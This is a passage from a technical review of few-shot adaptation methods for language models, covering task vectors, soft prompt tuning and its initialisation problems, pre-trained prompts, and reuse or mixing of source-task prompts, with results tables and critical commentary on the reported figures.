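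Each score averages over all the learning rates and step counts that Cao and Yogatama tried, so tuning on a large validation set does not inflate the results. The skill vector made a large difference only on NYT, the dataset most similar to the training datasets, where five examples added 3.3 points. On NewsQA it added at most 0.7 points, while full fine-tuning added up to 1.5. On TL;DR, whose summaries reword their source heavily, adaptation lowered the scores whichever part was trained.

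At least two of these cases left room for improvement, since the best models trained on the datasets themselves reached 44.79 on NYT and 14.27 on TL;DR. Going from 5 to 250 examples barely changed the skill vector's score, though it reduced the variation between settings, probably because averaging separately fitted vectors mostly removes noise. The second network's estimates did not help without the gradient descent. On NYT they scored 29.06, practically the same as no adaptation.

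### One vector in a pretrained language model

TAM and the skill-vector model both learned to use a task vector by training on labelled tasks. Large language models may acquire a similar ability from ordinary pretraining. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) found in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that in-context learning often behaves as if the model compresses the examples into one vector and then applies it to the new input. To test this, they copied the last token's hidden state at some layer from a prompt with solved examples into a prompt without examples. The model could then often perform the task.

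A task vector copied from the model requires no training, but its quality depends on how well the model handled the examples. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) instead trained the vector directly in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*. They added a single vector of 4,096 numbers to the last token's hidden state at the middle layer of a frozen Llama-3.1-8B and adjusted it by gradient descent. Average accuracy over seven tasks was 83.5%, compared with about 38% for a copied vector and just under 80% for in-context learning with eight examples. However, the vector was trained on hundreds of examples, so its accuracy is not a few-shot result and is not directly comparable with that of in-context learning.

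Adding more vectors did not reliably help. Separate vectors at the last five tokens raised the average to 86.4%, but vectors at those tokens in every fourth layer lowered it to 51.4%. Yang and colleagues suspect overfitting on the three simplest tasks, such as naming a country's capital. A trained vector was also specific to its task. The vector for SNLI, an entailment dataset, scored between 0 and 1.3% on five other tasks, but 46% on RTE, which uses the same label words.

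The choice of tokens can matter more than the number of vectors. Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, add trained vectors to the input embeddings of the existing tokens, so the prompt does not get longer. One vector goes to the last token and the words that introduce the answer, the other to the rest of the prompt. They explain the split with the gradients. Let g_t be the gradient of the loss at token t. If n tokens in a set S share one vector, and the total size of the change is ρ, the loss can fall by at most about

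Γ(S) = (ρ/√n) ‖Σ g_t‖

where the sum runs over the tokens in S. Gradients that point in different directions partly cancel in the sum. With separate vectors for sets A and B and the same total size, the limit is √(Γ(A)² + Γ(B)²), which is never less than Γ(A ∪ B).

In five language models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters, the combined gradients of the two sets were nearly perpendicular. The two vectors averaged 91.5% on 18 simple text tasks, such as translating single words, while in-context learning with 15 examples averaged 90.8%. A single vector shared by all the tokens scored 28 points lower on average where the two gradients were most aligned and 44 points lower where they were least aligned. Yang and colleagues' single vector probably avoided this problem because it acted on the last token alone. Ding and colleagues used up to 256 training examples per task and 64 more for development,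 so their result is not few-shot either.

They also examined what each vector contributed in a model that answers questions about images. Before adaptation, the correct first token often already ranked highest among the task's possible answers, yet the model almost never produced it. The vector on the last token and answer cue was enough to make the model answer, and adding the other vector improved its choice of answer. The two vectors therefore mostly brought out answers that the frozen model could already compute. Consistent with this, *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a copied vector, when inserted, acts like a single representative example in the prompt. If that is right, such a vector should work poorly on tasks that one example cannot convey.

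Finding a good vector in an ordinary pretrained model can take a long time. *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (Park, Choi et al., 2026) surveys methods that store a task in about 100 to 130,000 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. It reports that trained vectors can be sensitive to their starting values and settings, and that recent methods often need thousands to tens of thousands of training steps. TAM needs only a few steps because its shared weights have already been trained to make a short search sufficient.

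### When the new task needs an unfamiliar operation

Recent work on ARC, a collection of visual puzzles, tests task embeddings on less familiar tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The models are small networks trained on puzzles rather than language models, but like TAM, they have shared weights and a separate vector for each task.

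Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, tested VARC, an image transformer with 18 million parameters and a 512-number embedding for each task. Tuning only the embedding solved 13.0% of the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles at the first attempt, while tuning the embedding and the network together solved 48.8%. Poor search explains little of this gap, since trying eight embeddings per puzzle and keeping the one with the lowest training loss raised the score only to 14.8%. Unlike TAM's training, however, VARC's original training did not prepare the network for embedding-only adaptation. When both parts adapted together, replacing the embedding with fixed random numbers made little difference, so the network could largely ignore the embedding.

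A simpler experiment shows which new tasks a model can learn by tuning only an embedding. Deliège and colleagues defined 121 rules, each moving a coloured cell by up to five squares horizontally and up to five vertically. They trained models on some of the rules and then tuned only embeddings for the others. With 33 training rules, chosen so that each horizontal and each vertical distance appeared three times, the model could learn almost all the remaining rules. Models could not learn moves beyond the range of their training rules. A model trained on every purely horizontal and vertical move could not combine them into a diagonal one, because training had included no combinations. In one model that could move a cell by one square or by three, the researchers found no embedding that would move the cell by four.

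Embedding-only tuning can also fail to learn simple rules. With the VARC model trained on ARC puzzles, it solved 11.6% of these movement tasks at the first attempt, while tuning the whole network solved all of them.

Tuning only the embeddings failed even more severely in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025), which adapted a 7-million-parameter network trained on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to the harder ARC-AGI-2. This method scored near zero, and adding LoRA hardly helped. The best results came from updating the whole network, either throughout or after first tuning only the embeddings. The evidence is noisy because there were only 120 test puzzles and even the better methods solved few of them.

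Too few trainable parameters probably did not cause that failure. Embedding-only tuning had about 512,000 per puzzle, since the network used a separate 512-number embedding for each of about 1,000 rotated, reflected or recoloured versions of the puzzle. McGovern suggests that a related method, which searches only for the best vector, may lag behind full adaptation partly because it can combine operations the network has already learned but cannot add new ones. The same limit could explain the near-zero score of embedding-only tuning.

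## Why does prompt tuning often fail with a few dozen examples?

The first strong results for prompt tuning came from full datasets. Lester and colleagues trained each soft prompt on the whole training set of a SuperGLUE task, using T5 models of five sizes. Prompt tuning scored well below full fine-tuning on the small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew and had almost closed at 11 billion parameters. At that size, full fine-tuning scored 90.3, single prompts averaged 88.5, and a majority vote among five prompts scored 90.5.

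The largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was also the least sensitive to settings. It did well with a single vector, and it did well whether the vectors started as copies of real words' embeddings or as random numbers. Most of the smaller models needed more than one vector, and they did better when the vectors started as copies of word embeddings.

Some evidence even suggested that soft prompts overfit less than full fine-tuning. After training on QQP's question pairs, prompt tuning correctly classified 88.0% of MRPC's sentence pairs with no further training, compared with 74.1% for full fine-tuning. If training few parameters protected against overfitting in general, prompt tuning should have its greatest advantage when examples are scarcest.

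### The gap at 32 examples

Gu and colleagues found the reverse. They used the same 11-billion-parameter T5 with 100 prompt vectors, 32 training examples and 32 validation examples. Plain prompt tuning trailed full fine-tuning by 8 to 36 points on seven English datasets, including SST-2, where it had the low and erratic score mentioned earlier (70.5% against 91.4%). With the full training sets, it never trailed by more than 2 points, and on SST-2 it was slightly ahead (96.8% against 96.1%).

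Prompt tuning has difficulty finding a good prompt from 32 examples. The prompt is large enough for the task, since training on the full dataset produces an excellent prompt of the same size. Having too many trainable parameters cannot fully explain the difficulty, because full fine-tuning trains about 27,000 times as many on the same examples and does better.

Gu and colleagues blame the prompt's initial values. Lester and colleagues' results on smaller models suggested starting from real words, so Gu and colleagues tried four kinds: the label words, random vocabulary words, common words, and words from the task's own data. On SST-2, all four did worse than starting from random numbers, scoring between 57.0% and 58.9%. Their standard deviations were only 3 to 4 points because nearly every run ended close to chance. On BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about short passages, the label words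 scored 2 points higher than random numbers, and the other three scored about 3 points lower.

Adding ordinary text helped much more. With "It was ___" after the review, the soft prompt reached 87.6% on SST-2. Four other wordings gave between 81.2% and 86.0%, so the developer still has to find a good wording and good label words, which matter as much.

Prompt tuning may also fail because it gets too few updates. On SST-2, a prompt-tuning update took 0.8 seconds, compared with 4.4 for full fine-tuning, but prompt tuning needed so many more updates that it took longer overall. Lester and colleagues trained each prompt for 30,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.3. Gu and colleagues made 50 passes through the data in batches of 16, or 100 updates for 32 examples, at learning rates between 0.005 and 0.05. That may be too little training for a randomly initialized prompt.

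This complicates one of their main findings, that the gap closes by about 256 examples on the two datasets they checked. Fifty passes through 256 examples make 800 updates, so if they kept the same schedule, the prompts tuned on 256 examples also got eight times as many updates as those tuned on 32. Running plain prompt tuning for thousands of updates on the same 32 examples would separate the effect of more training from that of more data, but they report no such run.

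T5's pretraining may add to the difficulty. T5 is pretrained to fill gaps in text, with special marker tokens in both the input and the output, so the frozen model was never trained to continue ordinary text. Lester and colleagues therefore trained their T5 models for another 100,000 updates on text continuation before freezing them. When Gu and colleagues tried 10,000 such updates, accuracy on SST-2 rose to 77.6%, but accuracy on RACE-m, a set of school reading-comprehension questions with four options, fell from 34.7% to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

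### Pre-training the prompt

Their remedy, pre-trained prompt tuning or PPT, trains the prompt on an artificial task before it meets the real one. The model stays frozen throughout. From 10 gigabytes of web text, Gu and colleagues built one artificial task for each of three common forms of classification:

1. For tasks about pairs of sentences, the model reads two sentences and answers "yes" if the second directly follows the first, "maybe" if they come from different places in the same document, and "no" if they come from different documents.
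2. For multiple-choice tasks, the model reads one sentence and picks its neighbour from six candidates. One wrong candidate comes from the same document and four from others.
3. For tasks about single sentences, the model rates the sentiment of a sentence with one of five words, from "terrible" to "great". Web text carries no such ratings, so a smaller model, RoBERTa-base, supplies them, and Gu and colleagues discard the ratings in which it has little confidence.

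Each prompt trains for up to 200,000 updates on batches of 256, or about 51 million examples. For a new task, the developer copies the prompt for the matching form and continues training it on the 32 labelled examples. This changes the starting point but not the per-task budget, because all 409,600 parameters can still change.

The table gives accuracy, or F1 for CB, with standard deviations over five runs in brackets. SST-5 is a five-class version of SST-2, RACE-h is a harder version of RACE-m, and RTE and CB are entailment tasks.

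| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | Plain prompt | Plain prompt with added text | Pre-trained prompt | Pre-trained prompt with added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.4 (0.8) | 70.5 (15.5) | 87.6 (6.6) | 93.5 (0.3) | 93.8 (0.1) |
| SST-5 | 40.6 (2.0) | 32.3 (8.3) | 40.9 (2.7) | 50.2 (0.7) | 50.1 (0.5) |
| RACE-m | 62.9 (3.9) | 34.7 (8.2) | 53.5 (8.2) | 60.0 (1.2) | 62.5 (0.9) |
| RACE-h | 54.8 (3.0) | 31.6 (3.5) | 44.2 (6.4) | 53.0 (0.4) | 52.2 (0.7) |
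| BoolQ | 80.8 (2.4) | 61.0 (5.3) | 79.8 (1.5) | 66.4 (5.7) | 82.0 (1.0) |
| RTE | 64.1 (2.0) | 53.5 (3.5) | 56.8 (2.6) | 58.9 (1.6) | 59.8 (3.2) |
| CB | 86.5 (5.3) | 50.7 (4.1) | 66.5 (7.2) | 71.2 (6.2) | 73.2 (7.0) |

Pre-training the prompt improved every score over plain prompt tuning, and on the sentiment and reading tasks it made results vary much less between runs. Both methods used the same model, the same number of trainable parameters and the same 32 examples, so the improvement is good evidence that poor initialization causes much of the failure.

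Whether PPT matches full fine-tuning is less clear. Gu and colleagues conclude that it does better on most of the English datasets, but it beats fine-tuning on four of the seven only if the best of three PPT variants is chosen for each dataset. The basic version does better only on SST-2 and SST-5.

Those two are the sentiment tasks, where PPT used labelled data indirectly. RoBERTa-base learned to rate sentiment from Yelp-5, a set of customer reviews with star ratings, and its ratings of web sentences were then used to train the prompt. This artificial task is nearly the same as SST-5. Full fine-tuning used no Yelp ratings, so its deficit of almost 10 points on SST-5 reflects a difference in supervision as well as in method.

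PPT succeeded more clearly on the reading tasks. Gu and colleagues' artificial task needs no human labels, yet it raised scores by 25 points on RACE-m and 21 on RACE-h, to within 3 points of full fine-tuning. In Chinese, where they used another 11-billion-parameter model, CPM-2, PPT beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets, by 0.3 to 6.1 points.

Pre-training helped less on the sentence-pair tasks. On CB the pre-trained prompt scored 71.2, far below full fine-tuning's 86.5. The artificial task may be a poor match here, because it trains the prompt to produce "no" for sentences from unrelated documents. In an entailment task "no" means a contradiction, and contradictory sentences usually share a topic. A variant that recasts every task as multiple choice did better, at 82.2. On BoolQ, adding a few ordinary words to a plain prompt helped much more than pre-training it.

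### Attempts to stabilise training

Other researchers have used meta-learning to find good starting points. *Learning a Better Initialization for Soft Prompts via Meta-Learning* (2022) clusters pre-training data into practice tasks and uses MAML to find a prompt that adapts well to each. It reports better and more stable results than earlier methods on seven few-shot datasets, but all seven are sentiment tasks, so the results don't show whether the prompt adapts to other kinds of problem. *MetaPrompting* (2022) takes its practice tasks from other domains and reports gains on four datasets. *Dynamic Task Vector Grouping for Efficient Multi-Task Prompt Tuning* (2025) found that starting from prompts for labelled source tasks also helps at 4, 16 and 32 shots.

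In *PTP*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the training procedure instead. They used RoBERTa-large and a variant of prompt tuning that adds vectors at every layer. When only the random seed changed, scores on RTE had a variance of 1.45, compared with 0.12 for full fine-tuning. They plotted the loss and found sharp peaks, so a slight change to the input embeddings could raise it steeply.

They smoothed these peaks by training on each batch twice, once unchanged and once disturbed by random noise, masked words, or a small shift of the embeddings in the direction that most increases the loss. The embedding shift worked best, improving the SuperGLUE average by 1.94 points on BERT-large and 1.63 on RoBERTa-large, and scores also varied less between seeds. These experiments used frozen models but full training sets. Chen and colleagues report a similar gain of 2.34 points with 32 examples,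 but there they trained the whole model along with the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about few-shot learning with a frozen model.

*Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026) addresses slow convergence. It measures the geometric structure of the prompt vectors, finds that compact and stable structures are associated with better scores, and adds a loss term that favours such structures. It reports faster training and better results.

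Some poor results for prompt tuning probably come from training it too gently. *STT* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adapted RoBERTa-large with one, two or five examples per class. Full fine-tuning's average score over nine tasks rose from 43.8 with one example per class to 53.2 with five, while prompt tuning's rose only from 42.3 to 43.9. Adding a written template and using the model's own word predictions raised prompt tuning's five-example average to 48.9.

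But Yu and colleagues trained for 500 updates at a learning rate of 0.00002. Adam moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per update at most, so 500 updates could shift each prompt entry by only about 0.01. In every setting they also trained output weights, which made up over a million of the 1.08 million trained parameters. When they froze those weights on SST-2 and trained the prompt alone, all five runs scored between 53.3% and 53.8%. Runs with five different seeds would be unlikely to score so similarly unless training had barely changed anything.

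### Newer models

Soft prompts remain difficult to train on more recent models. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) still lists instability and sensitivity to the learning rate and starting point among the method's open problems. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers mostly use LoRA-based methods with text-generating models. Its comparison of seven methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct includes soft prompts, but at a default learning rate of 0.00005, which may again be too low.

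Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, used a rate 60 times higher for prompt tuning on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with ten examples per task on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning problems. They used 16 examples per task for GPT-2 on 26 language tasks and for a 3-billion-parameter Llama on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The table shows average accuracy over five draws of the examples.

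| Method | 26 language tasks, GPT-2 | MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B | BBH, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.9 | 35.8 | 40.9 |
| In-context learning | 35.6 | 41.2 | 50.4 |
| 32 vectors, random numbers | 39.4 | 34.3 | 34.4 |
| 32 vectors, random words | 41.4 | 39.2 | 50.8 |
| One vector per token of the examples, random words | 38.8 | 37.3 | 47.5 |
| One vector per token of the examples, copied from them | 43.2 | 43.6 | 56.3 |

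On BBH, the model scored 6.5 points lower with a trained, randomly initialized prompt than with no adaptation. Random vectors at the front of the input disrupt the model's behaviour from the first update, and a short training run may not correct this. LoRA and (IA)³ avoid this risk because they start with the model's behaviour unchanged.

A test on a model that finds objects in images supports this reading. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) compared five starting points for soft prompts tuned on ten examples. The best was the embedding of a blank space, which hardly affects the model. Prompts that started from it averaged 12.4 on a detection score, compared with 9.6 for prompts that started from a description of the task. The blank-space prompts also beat the unadapted model on all eight datasets where detection worked at all.

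Starting from real words improved results on all three benchmarks in Lu and colleagues' experiments but worsened them on SST-2 in Gu and colleagues'. The best starting point may depend on the model. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) trained soft prompts that make frozen models rate chatbot answers as people do. Starting from a written instruction generally worked better for Llama models, while random numbers worked slightly better for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. The Qwen model gave nearly the same results with every seed, but a 1-billion-parameter Llama remained unstable on one of the three rating tasks, despite 9,615 training examples.

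The last two rows of Lu and colleagues' table compare prompts of the same size. Starting the prompt from the labelled examples rather than from random words raised accuracy by 4 to 9 points and halved the variation between draws. However, the prompt then contains the answers to its own training examples, and the model can copy them. Lu and colleagues therefore hide each example's vectors while training on that example, and drop a few other vectors at random.

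They tested these precautions on a version that tunes vectors at every layer. Without the precautions, it scored 40.2 on MMLU and 51.4 on BBH, about the same as an equally large set of vectors initialized from random words (38.8 and 52.8). With the precautions, it scored 43.7 and 57.9. So the good initialization helped only when training could not exploit the copied answers.

With so few examples, it is also hard to choose the right amount of training. On BBH, prefix tuning that started from random words scored 42.2 after 4 passes through the examples, 52.7 after 32, and 50.5 after 64, the same level as in-context learning. The low score after 4 passes shows slow convergence, and the drop between 32 and 64 shows overfitting. Prefix tuning that started from the examples reached 57.9 after 16 passes and stayed there.

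The problem persisted in larger models. Lu and colleagues repeated the BBH test on five models with 12 to 32 billion parameters, from the Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. On all five, prefix tuning that started from random words scored 5 to 14 points below in-context learning, while tuning that started from the examples scored 3 to 6 points above it.

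## Can prompts learned on other tasks cut the budget to a few hundred numbers?

Starting from a pre-trained prompt makes few-shot prompt tuning more reliable, but training still has to adjust all 76,800 numbers in a BART-base prompt. Qin and colleagues' intrinsic prompt tuning uses prompts learned on other tasks to cut that count to 250. It relies on the hypothesis that good prompts for many different language tasks lie near one low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible prompts. A developer who knew that surface could find a prompt for a new task by searching only along it.

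### Compressing the prompts of 100 tasks

The first phase looks for the surface. Ordinary prompt tuning produces a soft prompt Pᵢ of 100 vectors for each training task i, and an autoencoder learns to compress these prompts. Its encoder, a single layer, turns the 76,800 numbers of Pᵢ into a short vector V with d entries. Its decoder expands V into a full-size prompt again:

P* = W₂ tanh(W₁V + b₁) + b₂

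Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the average over all training tasks of

L(Pᵢ*) + α‖Pᵢ* − Pᵢ‖²

The first term is the frozen model's loss on the labelled examples of task i when it uses the reconstructed prompt. The second is the reconstruction error, with a weight α of 200. Reconstruction error alone would be a poor guide, because a small numerical change to a prompt can affect the model's behaviour a great deal or not at all.

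In the second phase, the developer discards the encoder and freezes the decoder. For a new task, V starts as random numbers, and gradient descent changes only V to minimise the model's loss with the decoded prompt. Black-box tuning also searched over a short vector, but expanded it with a random matrix instead of a decoder learned from other tasks.

Qin and colleagues used 120 tasks from CrossFit, a collection that includes classification, question answering, summarisation and dialogue. Classification and regression tasks had 16 training examples and the others had 32, with validation sets of the same size. They trained the autoencoder on 100 randomly chosen tasks and tested it on the other 20. The first phase took up to a day on eight GPUs. An experiment in the second phase took up to about six hours on one GPU, so training few parameters did not make adaptation quick.

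### Results from 5 to 250 dimensions

With 250 trained numbers, the method recovered 97% of prompt tuning's performance on the 100 training tasks, using new examples, and 83% on the 20 unseen tasks. The 97% is weak evidence of transfer because the decoder had already learned to produce good prompts for those tasks. The table gives average absolute scores, which combine different measures, such as F1 for classification and word overlap for generated text.

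| Numbers trained per task | 100 training tasks | 20 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 31.2 | 26.8 |
| 50 | 31.2 | 24.0 |
| 100 | 32.1 | 26.3 |
| 250 | 32.0 | 33.7 |
| 76,800 (prompt tuning) | 32.6 | 40.1 |
| 139 million (full fine-tuning) | 35.2 | 40.7 |

On the training tasks, ten numbers work almost as well as 250. On the unseen tasks, the score falls as the budget grows from 5 to 50 numbers, then jumps at 250. There is no obvious reason for 50 numbers to do worse than 5, but each row has its own decoder, and some decoders may have transferred better than others. With only 20 test tasks, the curve is too irregular to show how many numbers a new task needs.

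With 250 trainable numbers, the method reaches 83% of full fine-tuning's average on unseen tasks and 91% on the training tasks. Its average on unseen tasks is also about 83% of prompt tuning's, because the two baselines have similar averages there.

The decoder can produce better prompts for unseen tasks than those it reconstructs from the encoder's output. When Qin and colleagues passed prompts already trained on unseen tasks through the encoder and decoder, the average score was 16.6, while searching for V directly gave 33.7. But the search doesn't always find the best prompt the decoder can produce. On the training tasks, it scored 31.7 with the original examples, while the reconstructed prompts scored 33.0.

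Qin and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 20, 40, 60 and 80 tasks, using vectors of 10 and 100 numbers, and performance on unseen tasks tended to rise with the number of training tasks. However, a decoder trained only on classification tasks transfers poorly to other kinds of task, and vice versa.

BART-large did not need fewer numbers than the smaller BART-base. Its results were similar overall but clearly worse with 5 or 10 numbers. Qin and colleagues suggest that the surface may be harder to find in a larger model. Compressing adapters instead of soft prompts worked better throughout, and with 2,000 numbers it beat full fine-tuning on the unseen tasks.

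Training only ten numbers also made results more consistent. Scores on the unseen tasks had an average standard deviation of 0.73 between runs, compared with 4.19 for prompt tuning. But the average score was also a third lower, and a search confined to so few dimensions will tend to end at similar solutions. Qin and colleagues got better scores by decoding the ten-number solution into a full prompt and continuing with ordinary prompt tuning. This reached 103.4% of plain prompt tuning's performance, with a standard deviation of 1.65, but it brought the budget back to 76,800 numbers.

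### How to read the 83%

The 83% is an average of ratios. For each unseen task, Qin and colleagues divide the score sᵢ of their method by the score pᵢ of prompt tuning, and then average:

(1/20) Σ sᵢ / pᵢ

The 83% average could come from every task reaching 83% of prompt tuning's score, or from 16 tasks matching that score and the other four reaching only 15% of it. The method outperformed prompt tuning on some types of task, including topic classification and reading comprehension, so it probably fell well below the average on others.

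Ratios also depend on how good the baseline is. If prompt tuning scores 2 on a hard task and the new method scores 4, the ratio is 200%, which can offset a complete failure on another task when the ratios are averaged. Guessing can also produce a high ratio. In a two-class task where prompt tuning reaches 60% accuracy, random guessing scores 50%, which is 83% of the baseline. Counting the tasks where the method clearly beat guessing would be more informative.

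The decoder's size hardly depends on the per-task budget. Almost all of its 59 million parameters are in W₂, so shortening V from 250 numbers to 5 shrinks the decoder by only 0.3%. For T5-XXL's 409,600-number prompt, a decoder with the same inner width would have about 315 million parameters. That is less than 3% of the model's size, compared with over 40% for the BART-base decoder. A shared decoder would therefore be a smaller relative burden on a large model, provided it could be trained on a few thousand labelled examples, roughly what the 100 tasks supplied.

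### Starting from the prompt of a similar task

Prompts from other tasks can also help without compression. *SPoT* (Vu, Lester and colleagues, 2021) trains a prompt on one or more source tasks, copies it, and continues training the copy on the new task. The per-task budget is the same as in prompt tuning, 76,800 numbers for T5-base.

The best source tested was a mixture of the eight GLUE tasks, which raised T5-base's average on SuperGLUE from 66.6 to 73.2. The headline gain of 10.1 points is larger because it is measured against a prompt trained for only 30,000 updates instead of 262,144. MNLI alone gave 72.6, while a mixture of 55 labelled datasets and unlabelled web text gave 67.9, so more source data was not always better. Prompts first trained on translation or commonsense reasoning tasks scored below ordinary prompt tuning.

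Since the choice of source matters so much, Vu and colleagues looked for a way to predict it. They trained a prompt on each task for 10,000 updates and treated it as a description of the task. If a₁, …, a_L and b₁, …, b_L are the vectors of two such prompts, their similarity is the average cosine over all pairs:

sim(A, B) = (1/L²) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

A second measure averages the vectors within each prompt, then takes the cosine between the two averages. By this measure, related tasks such as sentiment datasets tended to group together.

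Vu and colleagues tested 48 source prompts, three for each of 16 source tasks, on ten target tasks with about 250 to 9,000 training examples. Prompt tuning from scratch averaged 74.7. Starting from the most similar source prompt gave 76.7, and trying the nine most similar and keeping the best result gave 79.5. Trying all 48 and keeping the best gave 80.7. They chose the best results using the same validation data on which they report scores, so some of the gain from trying more prompts is luck.

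Similarity only moderately predicted the benefit, correlating significantly with it on four of the ten tasks. An MNLI prompt removed 19% of the errors on BoolQ despite a low similarity. None of these experiments was few-shot, and the method may be harder to apply with 32 examples, because the developer has to train a prompt on the new task to measure its similarity to others, and prompts trained on so few examples are often poor.

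*SharPT* (Pang, Yavuz and colleagues, 2023) avoids the search for a source task. It uses a mixture of 15 source tasks to train a set of "skill vectors" and a small network that expands any of these vectors into a soft prompt. A frozen sentence encoder picks the skill vector closest to each input. For a new task, SharPT freezes the skill vectors and trains the expanding network, the opposite of what Qin and colleagues do. On the same ten target tasks, it averaged 80.2, compared with 79.9 for full fine-tuning. However, it trains roughly 660,000 parameters, about 0.3% of T5-base's total and more than eight times as many as an ordinary soft prompt of 100 vectors.

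### Mixing source prompts

A prompt copied from a source task can lose what it learned there as training continues. *Attentional Mixtures of Soft Prompt Tuning for Parameter-efficient Multi-task Knowledge Sharing*, by Asai, Salehi and colleagues, introduces ATTEMPT, which keeps the source prompts fixed and adds them to a new trainable prompt in proportions that depend on the input. It uses six source prompts, trained on large datasets for entailment, paraphrase, sentiment and question answering.

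For each input, a small network turns the word embeddings into a query vector h. The score of prompt j is the dot product of h with a summary p̂ⱼ, which keeps the largest value in each dimension across the prompt's vectors. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

aⱼ = exp(p̂ⱼ·h / T) / Σₖ exp(p̂ₖ·h / T)

The temperature T controls how strongly the weights favour the highest score. The prompt for this input is then

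P = P_new + Σⱼ aⱼPⱼ

where the sum includes the source prompts and P_new itself. P_new therefore always has a weight of at least one, and the model can largely ignore the source prompts if they don't help.

This increases the per-task budget. In T5-base, P_new has 76,800 numbers and the network has about 155,000, for a total of about 232,000. If eight target tasks share the network, the budget falls to about 96,000 per task, which is still more than prompt tuning alone requires.

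With full training sets, the shared version averaged 85.8 on GLUE, compared with 72.2 for prompt tuning and 84.9 for full fine-tuning. Four of the eight GLUE tasks were also source tasks, and the prompt tuning baseline was weak. Vu and colleagues reached 81.2 with plain prompt tuning, using a different version of T5 of the same size and a long training run.

The revised paper, *ATTEMPT* (2022), also includes a few-shot experiment in which every method was first trained on GLUE tasks and then adapted to a new dataset with 4, 16 or 32 examples.

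| New task | Examples | Full fine-tuning | SPoT | ATTEMPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 4 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 61.8 |
| BoolQ | 32 | 58.4 | 61.2 | 65.3 |
| CB | 4 | 57.8 | 71.4 | 82.1 |
| CB | 32 | 81.8 | 64.3 | 85.7 |
| SciTail | 4 | 79.6 | 69.6 | 80.2 |
| SciTail | 32 | 82.0 | 71.9 | 80.2 |

ATTEMPT had its largest lead on CB with four examples. Its trainable prompt started as a copy of the prompt for MNLI, which is an entailment task like CB. Going from 4 to 32 examples added less than 4 points on CB and nothing on SciTail, another entailment task, so most of the performance came from the source tasks. CB's validation set has only 56 examples, so differences of a few points there mean little. On BoolQ, ATTEMPT with four examples did no better than always answering "yes", which is correct about 62% of the time.

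Asai and colleagues also tested whether mixing the six source prompts is enough by itself, by removing the new prompt and training only the network that sets the mixing weights. Accuracy fell from 77.1% to 50.9% on BoolQ and from 57.6% to 47.9% on WinoGrande, a two-option reasoning task where guessing scores 50%. Both tests used large training sets, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the drops, and the source prompts evidently lack information that these tasks require.

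*CrossPT* (Pouramini and Faili, 2025) uses weights that depend only on the task. Its prompts have 10 vectors, or 7,680 numbers in T5-base, and all the tasks share a linear layer with about 590,000 parameters that helps train the prompts. Most versions keep training the source prompts along with the new ones. Starting from pre-trained source prompts worked best with 8 examples, but training everything from scratch on several tasks at once did better with 32.

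With 32 examples, CrossPT averaged 76.1 on eight GLUE tasks, compared with 55.1 for prompt tuning and 73.4 for DEPT, which splits a prompt into a shorter prompt and low-rank matrices. The lead over DEPT comes entirely from CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability, where CrossPT scored 74.3 and DEPT 28.6. Researchers usually score CoLA with a correlation coefficient, but CrossPT's figure looks like accuracy, which is much higher. Without CoLA, DEPT leads CrossPT by 79.8 to 76.4, while CrossPT still leads prompt tuning by about 17 points. But CrossPT trained on all eight tasks together, so these results test sharing between known tasks, not adapting to a new one.

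### Adding and subtracting prompts

Belanec, Ostermann and colleagues (2024), in *Task Prompt Vectors*, combine tasks by simple arithmetic. A task prompt vector is the change that training made to a prompt:

τ = P_trained − P_start

To combine tasks a and b, they add both changes to a starting prompt:

P_new = P_start + λ(τ_a + τ_b)

The scale λ, between 0 and 1, is chosen on validation data. This combination needs no gradient training, and prompt tuning on a third task can start from the result.

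For this to be useful, a change learned from one random starting prompt should also work when added to another. With Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, switching the starting prompt changed scores by at most 0.4 points on every task. T5-base was less dependable, and its score on TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, fell from 95.5 to 26.5.

The table shows F1 scores for T5-base after training on 100 examples in total. Each method trains a full soft prompt, and ATTEMPT also trains its mixing network.

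| New task | Random start | Best single source prompt | Sum of two changes | ATTEMPT, two source prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciTail (entailment) | 75.6 | 87.8 | 88.1 | 83.6 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 47.6 | 80.8 | 80.3 | 79.6 |
| AG News (topics) | 50.4 | 83.4 | 83.0 | 20.7 |
| Yahoo Answers (topics) | 27.6 | 61.3 | 61.1 | 8.1 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 89.4 | 90.3 | 90.4 | 89.4 |

Reusing a prompt from a related task gained more than 30 points on three of the five tasks. Summing prompts added almost nothing, since the sum always scored within half a point of the best single source prompt. Summing is still useful in practice because a developer can combine existing prompts without retraining them or knowing beforehand which one is best.

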